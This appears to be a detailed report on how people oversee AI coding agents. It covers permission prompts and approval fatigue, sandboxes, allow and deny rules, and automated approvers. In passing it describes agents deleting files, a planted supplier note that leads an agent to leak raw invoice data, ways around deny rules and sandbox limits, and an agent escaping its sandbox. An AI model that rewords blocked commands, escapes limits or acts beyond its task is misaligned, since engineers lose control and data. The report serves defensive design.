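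Anthropic interprets the users' behaviour as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Some evidence supports this. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that they were following the work. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But a better model could explain the staff figures at least as well as better supervision.

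The same data are also compatible with experienced users supervising less. A new user who dislikes an edit can reject it at the prompt without interrupting. Once prompts are off, interrupting is the only way to object before the turn ends. Interruptions could therefore rise while total objections fell, and the study gives no count of rejected prompts. Many interruptions also aren't corrections. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. If corrections made up the same 32% of experienced users' interruptions, these users would be correcting Claude in about 3% of turns.

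Experience may not explain why people's habits changed. The auto-approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more inclined to trust an agent from the start, and people who disliked the tool would have left before reaching 750. As Anthropic points out, experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and everyone starts with defaults that favour manual approval in Claude Code.

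In data from Anthropic's API, through which other companies build on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls, and in Anthropic's checks it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

The study gives good evidence that experienced users supervise differently, but it doesn't show that they catch more of what matters, because Anthropic doesn't know how many harmful actions each group stopped in time. Interrupting works when an agent is spending twenty minutes on the wrong approach. It would probably not have saved the Mac user's home directory, because a deletion command can do its damage before anyone has read it. Such actions seem to be rare. Only 0.8% of the API tool calls in the study appeared irreversible, and watching and correcting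 may be enough for the rest. Anthropic argues from its findings that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. That is reasonable, even from a company with an interest in the answer, but irreversible actions still need a check before execution.

### Hedwig, an agent that learns when to check in

If developers differ so much, an agent could try to learn how often each one wants to be asked. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent built to do this. The researchers first surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The researchers also cite a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way over a single confirmation at the end.

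Hedwig records which actions the developer approves or denies, how carefully they review changes, how they correct the agent's output and plans, and whether the work passes its tests. It stores corrections and instructions as short notes and adds the relevant ones to later prompts, though the language model may not follow them. A small statistical model outside the language model uses the same records to decide whether an action needs a check-in.

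That statistical model is a logistic regression. It describes each proposed action by 13 numbers, including the size of the change, how much of the system it could affect, its security sensitivity, and how often the developer approved or denied similar actions. It then multiplies each number by a weight and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

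Here each *x* is one of the 13 numbers, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. If the score is high, the action goes ahead and appears only in the end-of-session summary. If the score is middling, the action goes ahead and Hedwig displays a line about it. If the score is low, the agent stops until the developer responds. After every decision, Hedwig adjusts the weights slightly to better predict what the developer did, and it saves them separately for each repository. For example, five approvals on a utility file make later check-ins there less likely, while three denials on an API file make them more likely.

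Some of Hedwig's limits don't depend on what it learns. If a developer forbids writing to a certain folder, Hedwig's software enforces the ban before it calculates any score. Developers can also inspect what Hedwig has inferred and withdraw a particular permission without losing the rest.

Shukla and colleagues evaluated Hedwig and Claude Code on the same two small programming tasks, which involved 11 write operations in total. No developers took part. The researchers trained Hedwig on 20 invented decisions by a "cautious" or a "permissive" developer, repeated three times, and wrote equivalent preferences into Claude Code's instruction file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which operations called for a check-in.

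| Agent and developer | Check-ins made | Check-ins required | Required ones made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Code, cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | 0 | – |
| Claude Code, permissive | 0 | 0 | – |

Claude Code let through two changes to function signatures (the inputs a function accepts and the output it returns), although it had explicit instructions to have such changes reviewed. Here again, a written rule failed where an enforced one held. But with only four required check-ins, each miss changes the result by 25 percentage points. Hedwig's learning had a modest effect. It checked in six times with the cautious developer and four times with the permissive one, and the judge considered all four unnecessary. The researchers explain that Hedwig deliberately keeps some checks even for trusting developers.

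They defend the extra check-ins by arguing that each takes "two seconds of developer time", a far smaller burden than an unreviewed change to an API. But two seconds is hardly long enough to judge whether a changed function signature will break somebody else's program. If each check-in took three minutes, the four unnecessary ones would have taken 12 minutes over two small tasks.

The larger problem is that Hedwig's statistical model predicts what the developer will approve, which is a good guide to risk only if the developer reviews what they approve. In the evaluation, Hedwig inferred from an approval rate of 90% or more that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. A careful engineer whose agent rarely errs would reach that rate, but so would one who approves everything unread. Hedwig also records how carefully people review changes, which might help distinguish the two, but the evaluation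 used invented decisions, so it can't show whether it does.

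## Permission prompts and why approval becomes a habit

Hedwig treats a developer's approval as evidence of what that developer wants. Approval matters more in an ordinary permission prompt, because the software runs the command as soon as the user approves it. The prompt therefore protects users only if they evaluate the command before approving it, and several studies from 2026 give some idea of how often they do.

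### What one prompt shows

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read and search files freely but needs approval to edit a file or run a shell command. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a common shell). It shows the command, `npm test`, with a short description, "Run the test suite", and a note that the user has to approve it. The user can answer yes, no, "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" or "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Three of the four answers run the command, and two of those also reduce the number of future prompts. The "don't ask again" answer creates a permanent allow rule for that command in that project folder. For file edits, the same answer lasts only until the session ends.

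Suppose this prompt appears while the agent is fixing the login test. `npm test` runs whatever the project's settings file lists under "test", so it may be less harmless than it looks. To judge it, the engineer would need to know what that entry contains, whether the agent has changed it since the session began, and whether the tests write to a database that anyone else uses. None of this is on the screen, and the description adds little because it comes from the agent.

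A bare command on a single line is the most common kind of prompt in commercial agents, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes it as the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws examples from 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file within the agent's reach. Zhong and colleagues list uninformative prompts as a contributing cause in 31 reports. In 80 reports, users had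 let the agent's actions through automatically. People write such reports when they have found a fault or suffered a loss, so the counts don't measure how often uninformative prompts or automatic approvals occur in ordinary use.

An engineer may fully understand a command and still lack the facts to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and some steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. A prompt that shows only this last step can't reveal that the agent had earlier copied the raw rows into the file. A coding agent could create the same problem by copying customer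 records into a test file and later asking to publish the tests.

### How warnings lose their effect

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences. Psychologists call this habituation, and security researchers studied it in web browsers long before coding agents existed. When a browser warns that it can't confirm a website's identity, the cause is often an expired certificate or a badly configured server, so the user clicks through and nothing bad happens. After enough of these warnings, the user recognises them by their shape and dismisses them without reading. A warning about a real impostor looks much the same, so the user dismisses it too.

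In Hossain and colleagues' summary, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate, and Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they install an app. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues, which found that habituation was weaker when warnings changed their appearance. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that the effect of browser warnings depends strongly on their design. So a prompt that always looks the same and is almost always harmless encourages habituation, though habituation isn't inevitable.

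Coding agents produce that kind of prompt. According to *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026), when Amazon's agent Kiro was asked to fix a failing test, it used to stop for approval before running the tests, before editing the source file, and before rerunning the tests. Approving also brings an immediate reward, since the work continues. Refusing means more typing, and not answering leaves the agent idle.

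Some developers say they have become less careful about permission requests over time. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 33.6% reported becoming less careful, which the researchers consider a likely underestimate. 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

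### Approval and bypass rates

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post on how it built auto mode gave a figure of 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

The figures for Kiro's command-line version are similar. In Giri and Raina's one-week sample of interactive sessions, 15.8% of tool calls triggered a prompt, and users approved 97.1% of the prompts. Users started 13.4% of sessions with all tools trusted, which is Kiro's bypass mode. Both companies published their figures while launching an automated approver to replace most prompts, so they had a reason to present prompts as a failure. Still, the two approval rates are close, and both come from usage data rather than users' recollections.

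The 97% approval rate leaves out commands that users have exempted from prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow whole interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The wording leaves it unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. An engineer who has allowed Python never sees a prompt for a Python command, however dangerous.

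A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users read the prompts, since nearly all requests deserve approval. Anthropic writes that a rate this high suggests many users click through "reflexively". But suppose that 2 of every 10,000 prompts are for dangerous actions. A perfect reviewer who refused only those two would approve 99.98%, and one who approved everything unread would approve 100%. Actual users refused about 300 in 10,000. If danger is that rare, they must have refused most of those for other reasons, perhaps because the agent had chosen a clumsy approach or they had changed their minds.

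Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they can object. But a plan for a new feature gives an engineer far more to disagree with than `npm test` does. To find out whether people read permission prompts, someone has to show them a command they should reject.

### Anthropic's experiment with a planted command

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but Anthropic didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

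Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it. Anthropic's automated approver blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. With this many testers, chance alone would shift the overall refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way, so any serious doubt has to be about the study's design.

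The testers weren't working on their own code or on a real project, and a person who believes an environment is disposable may reasonably approve a deletion there. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Engineers working on a live system would therefore probably catch more than 13.6%. The bias could also run the other way, because people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

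Each tester also saw only one planted command. The result could mean that every engineer catches one dangerous command in seven or, equally well, that one engineer in seven reads everything and the rest read nothing. The difference matters to a company deciding whom to give access to a production database. The decline from 17% to 5% also compares different people, since nobody was tested twice. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the command appeared, or how many testers had passed 50 prompts by then. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, they would be overrepresented in the late group, and that would account for part of the decline, instead of repetition.

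Finally, Anthropic paid for the study and published it in the announcement that made its automated approver the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obviously dangerous they were. Willison (2026) still accepts the main point, writing in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that "confirmation fatigue is real". He asks for independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claim about prompt injection.

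In two smaller experiments, neither run by a vendor, people refused far more often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to approve or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests from office work, half of them unsafe. A quarter of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action.

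| Experiment | People | Requests each | Requests to refuse | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | varied, over 50 for some | 1 | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 12 | 6 | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 34 | 18 | 7 | 59.7% |

The three studies differ in their participants, tasks and wording, so no single factor explains the gap. One plausible factor is how often participants should have refused a request. A person who has just refused two bad requests has a reason to read the next one, whereas Anthropic's testers had seen only ordinary prompts before the planted one. Real programming is much more like the testers' situation.

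Approval rates in Yan's study also varied widely between actions. Participants approved an unrequested phone call to the airport 88.2% of the time, but an unrequested public post about the user's trip only 20.6% of the time. The prompts described both actions in plain language, but the harm from the public post was easier to picture.

Evidence from real sessions is thinner. @IT's report of the usage data gave a 6.3% rate of serious unrequested harm under manual approval, but didn't say what it was a percentage of. Anthropic's announcement shows that the rate covers only sessions its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, so it can't serve as an estimate for ordinary sessions.

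### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents and asked directly about the same habit. They offered $6 for a valid response and received 583 submissions, 492 through social media posts and referrals and the rest through Prolific. They removed 122 for faults such as missing answers, failed attention checks and duplication. In five of these, the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. They then dropped 251 that had taken under 13 minutes, all from the social media channel. Pilot participants had taken a median of 24 minutes. After inspecting 38 suspicious cases by hand, they excluded seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". Screening this strict may well have removed some honest people who answer quickly, as the researchers acknowledge.

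In the survey, respondents reported how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet and outside services.

People who read the agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents who inspected diffs, however, approved four of the seven types less readily, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The researchers suggest that a diff gives a reviewer something concrete to check, which the typical command prompt doesn't.

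Respondents who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approvals either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear more of these stories and click through more prompts, but after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds of careless approval were still about 2.8 times as high. The estimate was less certain among respondents from social media than in the sample as a whole. The researchers suggest that the better-informed respondents may have moved their attention from approving actions to watching the agent work, but the survey can't test that. It gives no sign that awareness alone makes people more careful, though it doesn't show that learning about incidents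 causes carelessness.

Self-reports could distort these findings in either direction. Few people like to admit that they approve things unread, so the real shares may be higher. But the 61% may also overstate carelessness, because approving a familiar command at a glance is often sensible, and the figure includes respondents who study every deletion but approve web searches without close review. The survey also didn't ask about allow rules, so some respondents may have exempted their routine commands from prompts while others had not. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a reported habit, not a mistake. Anthropic's experiment measures mistakes better, despite its artificial setting.

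### How often a harmful approval gets through

A rough calculation shows what a low catch rate could mean in practice. Let *n* be the number of prompts an engineer answers each day, *q* the share that are dangerous, and *c* the share of dangerous ones that the engineer refuses. The average number of working days between harmful approvals is then

1 / (*n* × *q* × (1 − *c*))

If an engineer gets 200 prompts a day and 1 in 5,000 is dangerous, the engineer will see a dangerous prompt every 25 working days on average. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, the engineer would approve 86.4% of these, or an average of one about every 29 working days. Roughly one engineer in six would approve a dangerous prompt within the first week.

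Nobody has measured the 1 in 5,000, which is purely an assumption. Two hundred prompts is a heavy day. At Kiro's rate of asking, it would take nearly 1,300 tool calls, although Anthropic does write of "dozens or hundreds" of such decisions a day. The result depends mostly on these inputs:

| Prompts a day | Dangerous prompts | Share caught | Working days between harmful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
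| 200 | 1 in 5,000 | 13.6% | 29 |
| 200 | 1 in 5,000 | 5% | 26 |
| 200 | 1 in 5,000 | 0% | 25 |
| 200 | 1 in 500 | 13.6% | 3 |
| 200 | 1 in 50,000 | 13.6% | 289 |
| 20 | 1 in 500 | 13.6% | 29 |
| 20 | 1 in 500 | 75% | 100 |

The third row describes an engineer who approves everything or works in bypass mode. On these assumptions, answering 200 prompts a day at the testers' level of attention adds only four days to the average gap between harmful approvals. Even at two seconds per prompt, this would take the engineer nearly seven minutes a day.

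Under these assumptions, a team of fifty engineers would approve something harmful 1.7 times every working day, and most companies would notice if that led to deleted databases. So either dangerous prompts are rarer than the assumed 1 in 5,000, or engineers catch more of them when the system is their own, or many dangerous commands happen to do little damage. Each of these would make serious losses less frequent, but only a higher catch rate would also make the prompts a better safeguard.

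### Which prompts are worth asking

The sixth row of the table has a tenth as many prompts and the same 29 days. If a tool stops asking about harmless commands, it still asks about the dangerous ones, and the engineer is better off only if she uses the time saved to read them. In Yan's study, a second group of participants wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided every action by hand. The comparison isn't clean, because people with rules saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, but it doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts automatically lead to better answers.

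Showing fewer prompts helps mainly because it gives people time to examine the evidence. Hossain and colleagues showed three other groups of 20 volunteers more information than the conventional prompt included. People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, 43.3% when they saw the exact file and recipient, and 32.5% when they also saw the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps. A fourth version contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment contained data from the raw invoice rows. With it, people approved 24.2%. That last improvement could be chance with groups this small, but the overall decline is large. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

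Reading the evidence in the consequence statement raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds. At that rate, 200 prompts a day would take an engineer almost two hours, which few would tolerate for long, while 20 would take 11 minutes.

Those twenty should be the ones with the highest stakes, and people already try to divide their attention this way. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. They can do so only if the prompt makes the stakes visible. If a script called `setup.py` deletes files, a prompt that shows only the script's name doesn't reveal the deletion.

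In the login repair, the agent shouldn't need a prompt to run the tests in an isolated copy of the project or to edit the session file, which version control can restore, but it should need one to reset the database. A useful prompt would name the database and show how many records it holds, who else has used it today and when the last backup ran, next to the engineer's own words, "fix the failing login test". Those facts should come from the system's records instead of the agent's description, since the agent may be mistaken. If the software can't tell whether a backup exists, the prompt should display "unknown", so the engineer has a reason to stop and check before answering.

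## Access limits enforced outside the model

A permission prompt could have saved the Mac user's home directory only if the user had noticed the `~/` at the end of the command. If the operating system had let the agent write only to the project folder, it would have blocked the deletion of anything outside that folder, even if the user had approved the command. Such a limit works even when nobody is paying attention and the model has misread its instructions. But somebody has to decide in advance what the agent may reach, and some of the limits coding tools offer are weaker than they look.

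### Approval policy and sandbox

Engineers often confuse two controls. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. The sandbox determines which files and networks a command can reach once it runs, even if someone has approved it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes them as separate settings in Codex, which an engineer can combine in different ways:

| Sandbox | Approval policy | What the agent can do about the login bug |
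|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Never ask | Read the code and explain the bug, but change nothing |
| Workspace-write | Ask on request | Edit and test in the project folder, and ask before writing elsewhere or using the network |
| Workspace-write | Never ask | Edit and test in the project folder, with no way to request more |
| Full access | Never ask | Anything the engineer's own account can do |

The combinations in the two bottom rows both run without prompts, but only one restricts the agent at all, by confining it to a folder. Codex suggests the combination in the second row for folders under version control. It suggests read-only access for other folders, where an overwritten file may have no earlier version to restore.

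In Claude Code, the permission mode and a set of stored rules determine whether a tool call needs approval. The sandbox is a separate feature that is off by default. Once a user turns it on, Claude Code can run most sandboxed commands without asking, or the user can keep the approval prompts. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it, under the permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless it is configured to exit instead. Anthropic considers the sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine closes most of these gaps.

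Allow rules can also let commands run outside the sandbox, which is easy to miss. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, a command that matches an allow rule runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. In Claude Code, when a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In Manual mode the user normally has to approve the retry, but an allow rule that matches the command approves it too. An engineer who allows `curl *`, a command for transferring data over the internet, may only want fewer interruptions, but she also gives the agent a way around the network limits unless she turns these retries off.

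### How rules match

Claude Code checks each tool call against its deny rules, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. Suppose an engineer denies `git push *`, which uploads changes to a shared server, and allows `git push origin login-fix`, which uploads only the branch with the login repair. Claude Code still blocks the `login-fix` push, because the deny rule matches first. To allow it, she has to remove or narrow the deny rule. Codex labels its rules "forbidden", "prompt" and "allow", and applies the most restrictive one that matches.

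The asterisk stands for any text, so its position matters. `git log *` lets the agent view the project's history, while `git *` allows every git command, including those that destroy it. A space before the asterisk also matters, because `ls *` covers the command that lists files, but `ls*` also covers the unrelated program `lsof`.

Agents often chain several commands on one line. If a rule allowing a harmless first command approved the whole line, a deletion later in the line could run unseen. Both tools therefore split the line and check each part, though Codex does this only for simple chains. It treats a line with variables, wildcards or other shell features as a single command, so a rule for one part doesn't approve the rest.

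All these rules compare text, and the same action can be written in many ways. Anthropic notes, for example, that a deny rule for `git push *` doesn't catch a push command with an extra option before the word "push". It says such a rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". This matters even without an attacker, because an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle may well try writing the command another way.

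In Claude Code, a rule that denies reading a password file stops Claude's file tools and common commands that name the file, but not a script that opens it. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the same rule to the sandbox's limits, and the operating system blocks the script as well.

### Why `python:*` allows almost anything

The allow rule `Bash(python:*)` approves every shell command that starts with `python`, and such a command can run any Python program. Python can delete files without `rm`, the usual deletion command, so a deny rule for `rm` doesn't prevent deletion. Anthropic calls such allow rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any shell command.

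Broad shell allow rules are common. In Anthropic's June 2026 figures, 49.5% of active command-line users had a shell allow rule, 5% allowed any command and 43% had broad interpreter rules. Even if the last two percentages cover only users with a shell allow rule, about one active user in four had switched off most of the protection that shell prompts offer, at least in some projects. The figures count stored rules but don't show where people use them, so some of these users may have sensibly done this in a disposable container.

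An agent working on a Python project runs Python constantly, so a rule allowing all Python commands removes dozens of prompts at once. Rules for package managers, which install a project's components and run its scripts, can be just as broad, because the agent may be able to edit those scripts. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside both kinds of rule so that the commands go to its automated approver. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules "will inevitably be incomplete".

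A narrower rule can allow only one script, but it offers little protection if the agent can rewrite that script. A sandbox handles interpreters better because the operating system checks each file and connection the program tries to use, however the command is worded.

### Files and networks

With its sandbox on, Claude Code lets commands write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. By default, they can still read almost everything on the computer, including files that hold passwords and login keys. They can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of allowed ones, which starts empty. Codex also limits writing to the workspace by default, and it turns network access off.

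File limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent that can read the whole disk and contact any server could send the engineer's login keys to a stranger. An agent with no network access but permission to write anywhere could alter a startup file, which would later run outside the sandbox with full network access.

A list of approved destinations is a coarse filter, because a site from which the team downloads code usually accepts uploads too, and allowing it gives data a way out. Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the destination's name and by default doesn't inspect encrypted content. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Its configuration sends eligible approval requests to an automated approver instead of the user, so detecting a bad connection may depend on a second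 model.

### Credentials, production and the main branch

A sandbox on a laptop can't control what a remote server does once the server has accepted a password. If the agent has an administrator's password for a database and can reach the server, a command that deletes customer records looks like any other permitted traffic. The credential itself therefore has to limit what the agent can do. It might give access only to the test database, or allow only reading from one repository, and expire after an hour.

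Claude Code can withhold credentials from sandboxed commands or mask them. With masking, the command receives a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real credential into requests to approved servers. The command can't leak the real credential, but the agent can still do anything that credential permits. The engineer has to list each credential to protect, because Claude Code has no built-in list. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts work.

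Production needs its own credentials, kept off the machine where the agent works. Replit's agent could delete live records because development and production shared one database, and at Amazon, Kiro worked with an engineer's unexpectedly broad permissions. Anthropic's internal log records an agent attempting migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, a vendor blog post from Formal, points out that a lot of software needs secrets to run, which makes separate credentials for development, staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) and production especially valuable. With that separation, an agent that mistakes the live database for the test one cannot log in.

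The main branch, from which a team usually releases its software, needs similar protection. Hosting services such as GitHub let a team block direct pushes to a branch and accept only pull requests that meet set conditions, such as a colleague's approval. The server applies these rules to the change it receives, so it doesn't matter how the agent wrote the command. Some accounts can override the protection, so an agent shouldn't have their credentials.

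### Who may change the limits

Neither the agent nor a repository it works on should be able to expand the agent's permissions. Either could otherwise do so easily, because coding tools keep their settings in ordinary files. The agent routinely edits files, and a downloaded repository can include its own settings file.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to the tool's own settings, even in the project folder, where it allows other writes, and no allow rule can override this. Codex likewise makes its settings folder in the workspace read-only. Claude Code also ignores the allow rules in a project's shared settings until the user accepts a dialog that lists them, but it applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent. Codex loads a project's rules only if the user has marked the project as trusted.

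The products don't follow the principle perfectly. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could re-enable retries outside the sandbox after the user had turned them off. Bypass mode still removes the prompts that protect the settings files from Claude's own editing tools, and the sandbox doesn't cover those tools. The trust dialog is also a prompt, so a hurried engineer may accept it without reading it.

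In a company, administrators can set limits that engineers can't loosen. Claude Code gives these managed settings priority over all others, and users can't re-allow something that a managed rule denies, as an administrators' guide from the University of Vermont notes. Administrators can also:

- require the sandbox, and stop Claude Code from starting without it
- turn off retries outside the sandbox
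- disable bypass mode
- ignore every permission rule except the company's own

OpenAI's configuration for its own staff permits only the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, which rules out full access. In Claude Code, even under managed settings, engineers can use their personal settings to exempt particular commands from the sandbox, which can let the agent get around the limits. Engineers can also type any command into an ordinary terminal, but this doesn't weaken the limits, because they are meant for the agent.

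### Sorting the actions of one project

Suppose the login bug is in a web application with a test database of invented customers, which three engineers share, and a production database of real customers. For each action, the engineer can ask whether she could undo it and whom it would affect if it went wrong. Anthropic graded harm in a similar way for its usage study, from 0 for overwriting a scratch file to 10 for leaking a company's entire source code.

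| Action | Can she undo it? | Whom could it affect? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit source files | Yes, with version control | The engineer | Allow |
| Run the tests on the test database | Yes, by rebuilding the test data | The engineer, at times the team | Allow |
| Push to the agent's own branch | Mostly | The team, which can ignore it | Allow |
| Install a new package | Only in part, since its code may already have run | Anything the agent can reach | Ask |
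| Reset the test database | The original data, but not colleagues' changes | Three engineers | Ask |
| Contact an unfamiliar website | No, if data has left | Possibly the whole company | Ask |
| Read production error logs | No, if they expose personal data | Customers | Ask |
| Read the production password | Only by replacing it everywhere | Customers | Deny |
| Push to the main branch | Yes, but a release may already have started | The team and customers | Deny |
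| Change production data | Only as far as the last backup | Customers | Deny |
| Edit the agent's own permissions | Yes, but not what the agent does with them | Anything the new rules permit | Deny |

The allowed actions are frequent and easy to reverse, so prompts for them would mostly train the engineer to click through without reading. The actions marked "ask" should go to her for approval because she may know something the agent doesn't, such as whether a colleague is halfway through a long test or whether the package is the one she meant.

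A "deny" rule stops the agent from changing production data, but the engineer can still change it herself through the company's normal release process. An approval prompt would be a poor substitute, because one careless "yes" could wipe out the company's customer records, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command.

In Claude Code, part of the table might look like this:

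```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Edit(/src/**)", "Bash(npm test)",
              "Bash(git push origin login-fix)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(npm install *)", "Bash(npm run db:reset)"],
    "deny":  ["Read(./.env.production)"]
  }
}
```

This file omits most of the denials because stronger controls elsewhere enforce them. The code server protects the main branch, and the agent has no password for the production database.

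The file also shows why rules alone can't contain a coding agent. Running the tests runs the source code, which the agent is allowed to edit, so the first two allow rules together let it run any program it can write, much as `python:*` does. Those rules are safe only if a sandbox or container limits what the tests can reach.

### Costs, and the harm that remains

Most database drivers, the components that connect a program to a database, don't use the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox, so tests that need a database can't connect to it even if its server is on the approved list. Anthropic suggests exempting the script that needs the database from the sandbox and adding an ask rule for it. The script then runs with the engineer's full access, and she gets a prompt for the most routine command in the project. She could instead run the whole agent in a container that can reach the test database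 but not production, which protects her better but takes more work to build.

Other common tools also fail in the sandbox, including Docker, which runs software in containers, and, on Macs, git connections that use SSH keys. Each exemption lets some of this work continue but weakens the sandbox's protection. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. It wrote this while introducing its automated approver as an alternative, but its troubleshooting pages support the description. The maintenance burden can also reduce safety, because an engineer whose legitimate commands keep failing may switch to bypass mode.

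Even a well-configured agent can do damage inside the permitted area. It can delete work that the engineer hasn't saved to version control, corrupt shared test data, or upload private code to an approved site. It can also leave a harmful script in the project that the engineer later runs in her own terminal with full access. The sandbox is also software with flaws, as OpenAI found when its long-running agent discovered a way out.

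Access limits also don't prevent bad code. If the agent "fixes" the login bug by making every session last a year, it edits only a file it was allowed to edit, and the change reaches customers through the normal release process.

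## Approval by a second model

An automated approver uses a second model to judge whether an agent's action falls within the assigned task, such as whether "fix the failing login test" covers resetting a database that three engineers share. A sandbox can keep the agent inside the project folder but can't make that judgement, and the engineer who gets the permission prompts may no longer read them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all released automated approvers in 2026, and Claude Code now uses its version by default.

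### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. It began in March 2026 as an optional preview for customers on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. When the agent proposes a tool call, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It applies the user's deny rules and explicit ask rules, which still block the call or prompt the user, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains.
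2. It runs calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and calls that match a narrow allow rule.
3. It runs edits to files inside the project folder without a check, because the engineer can review them later through version control.
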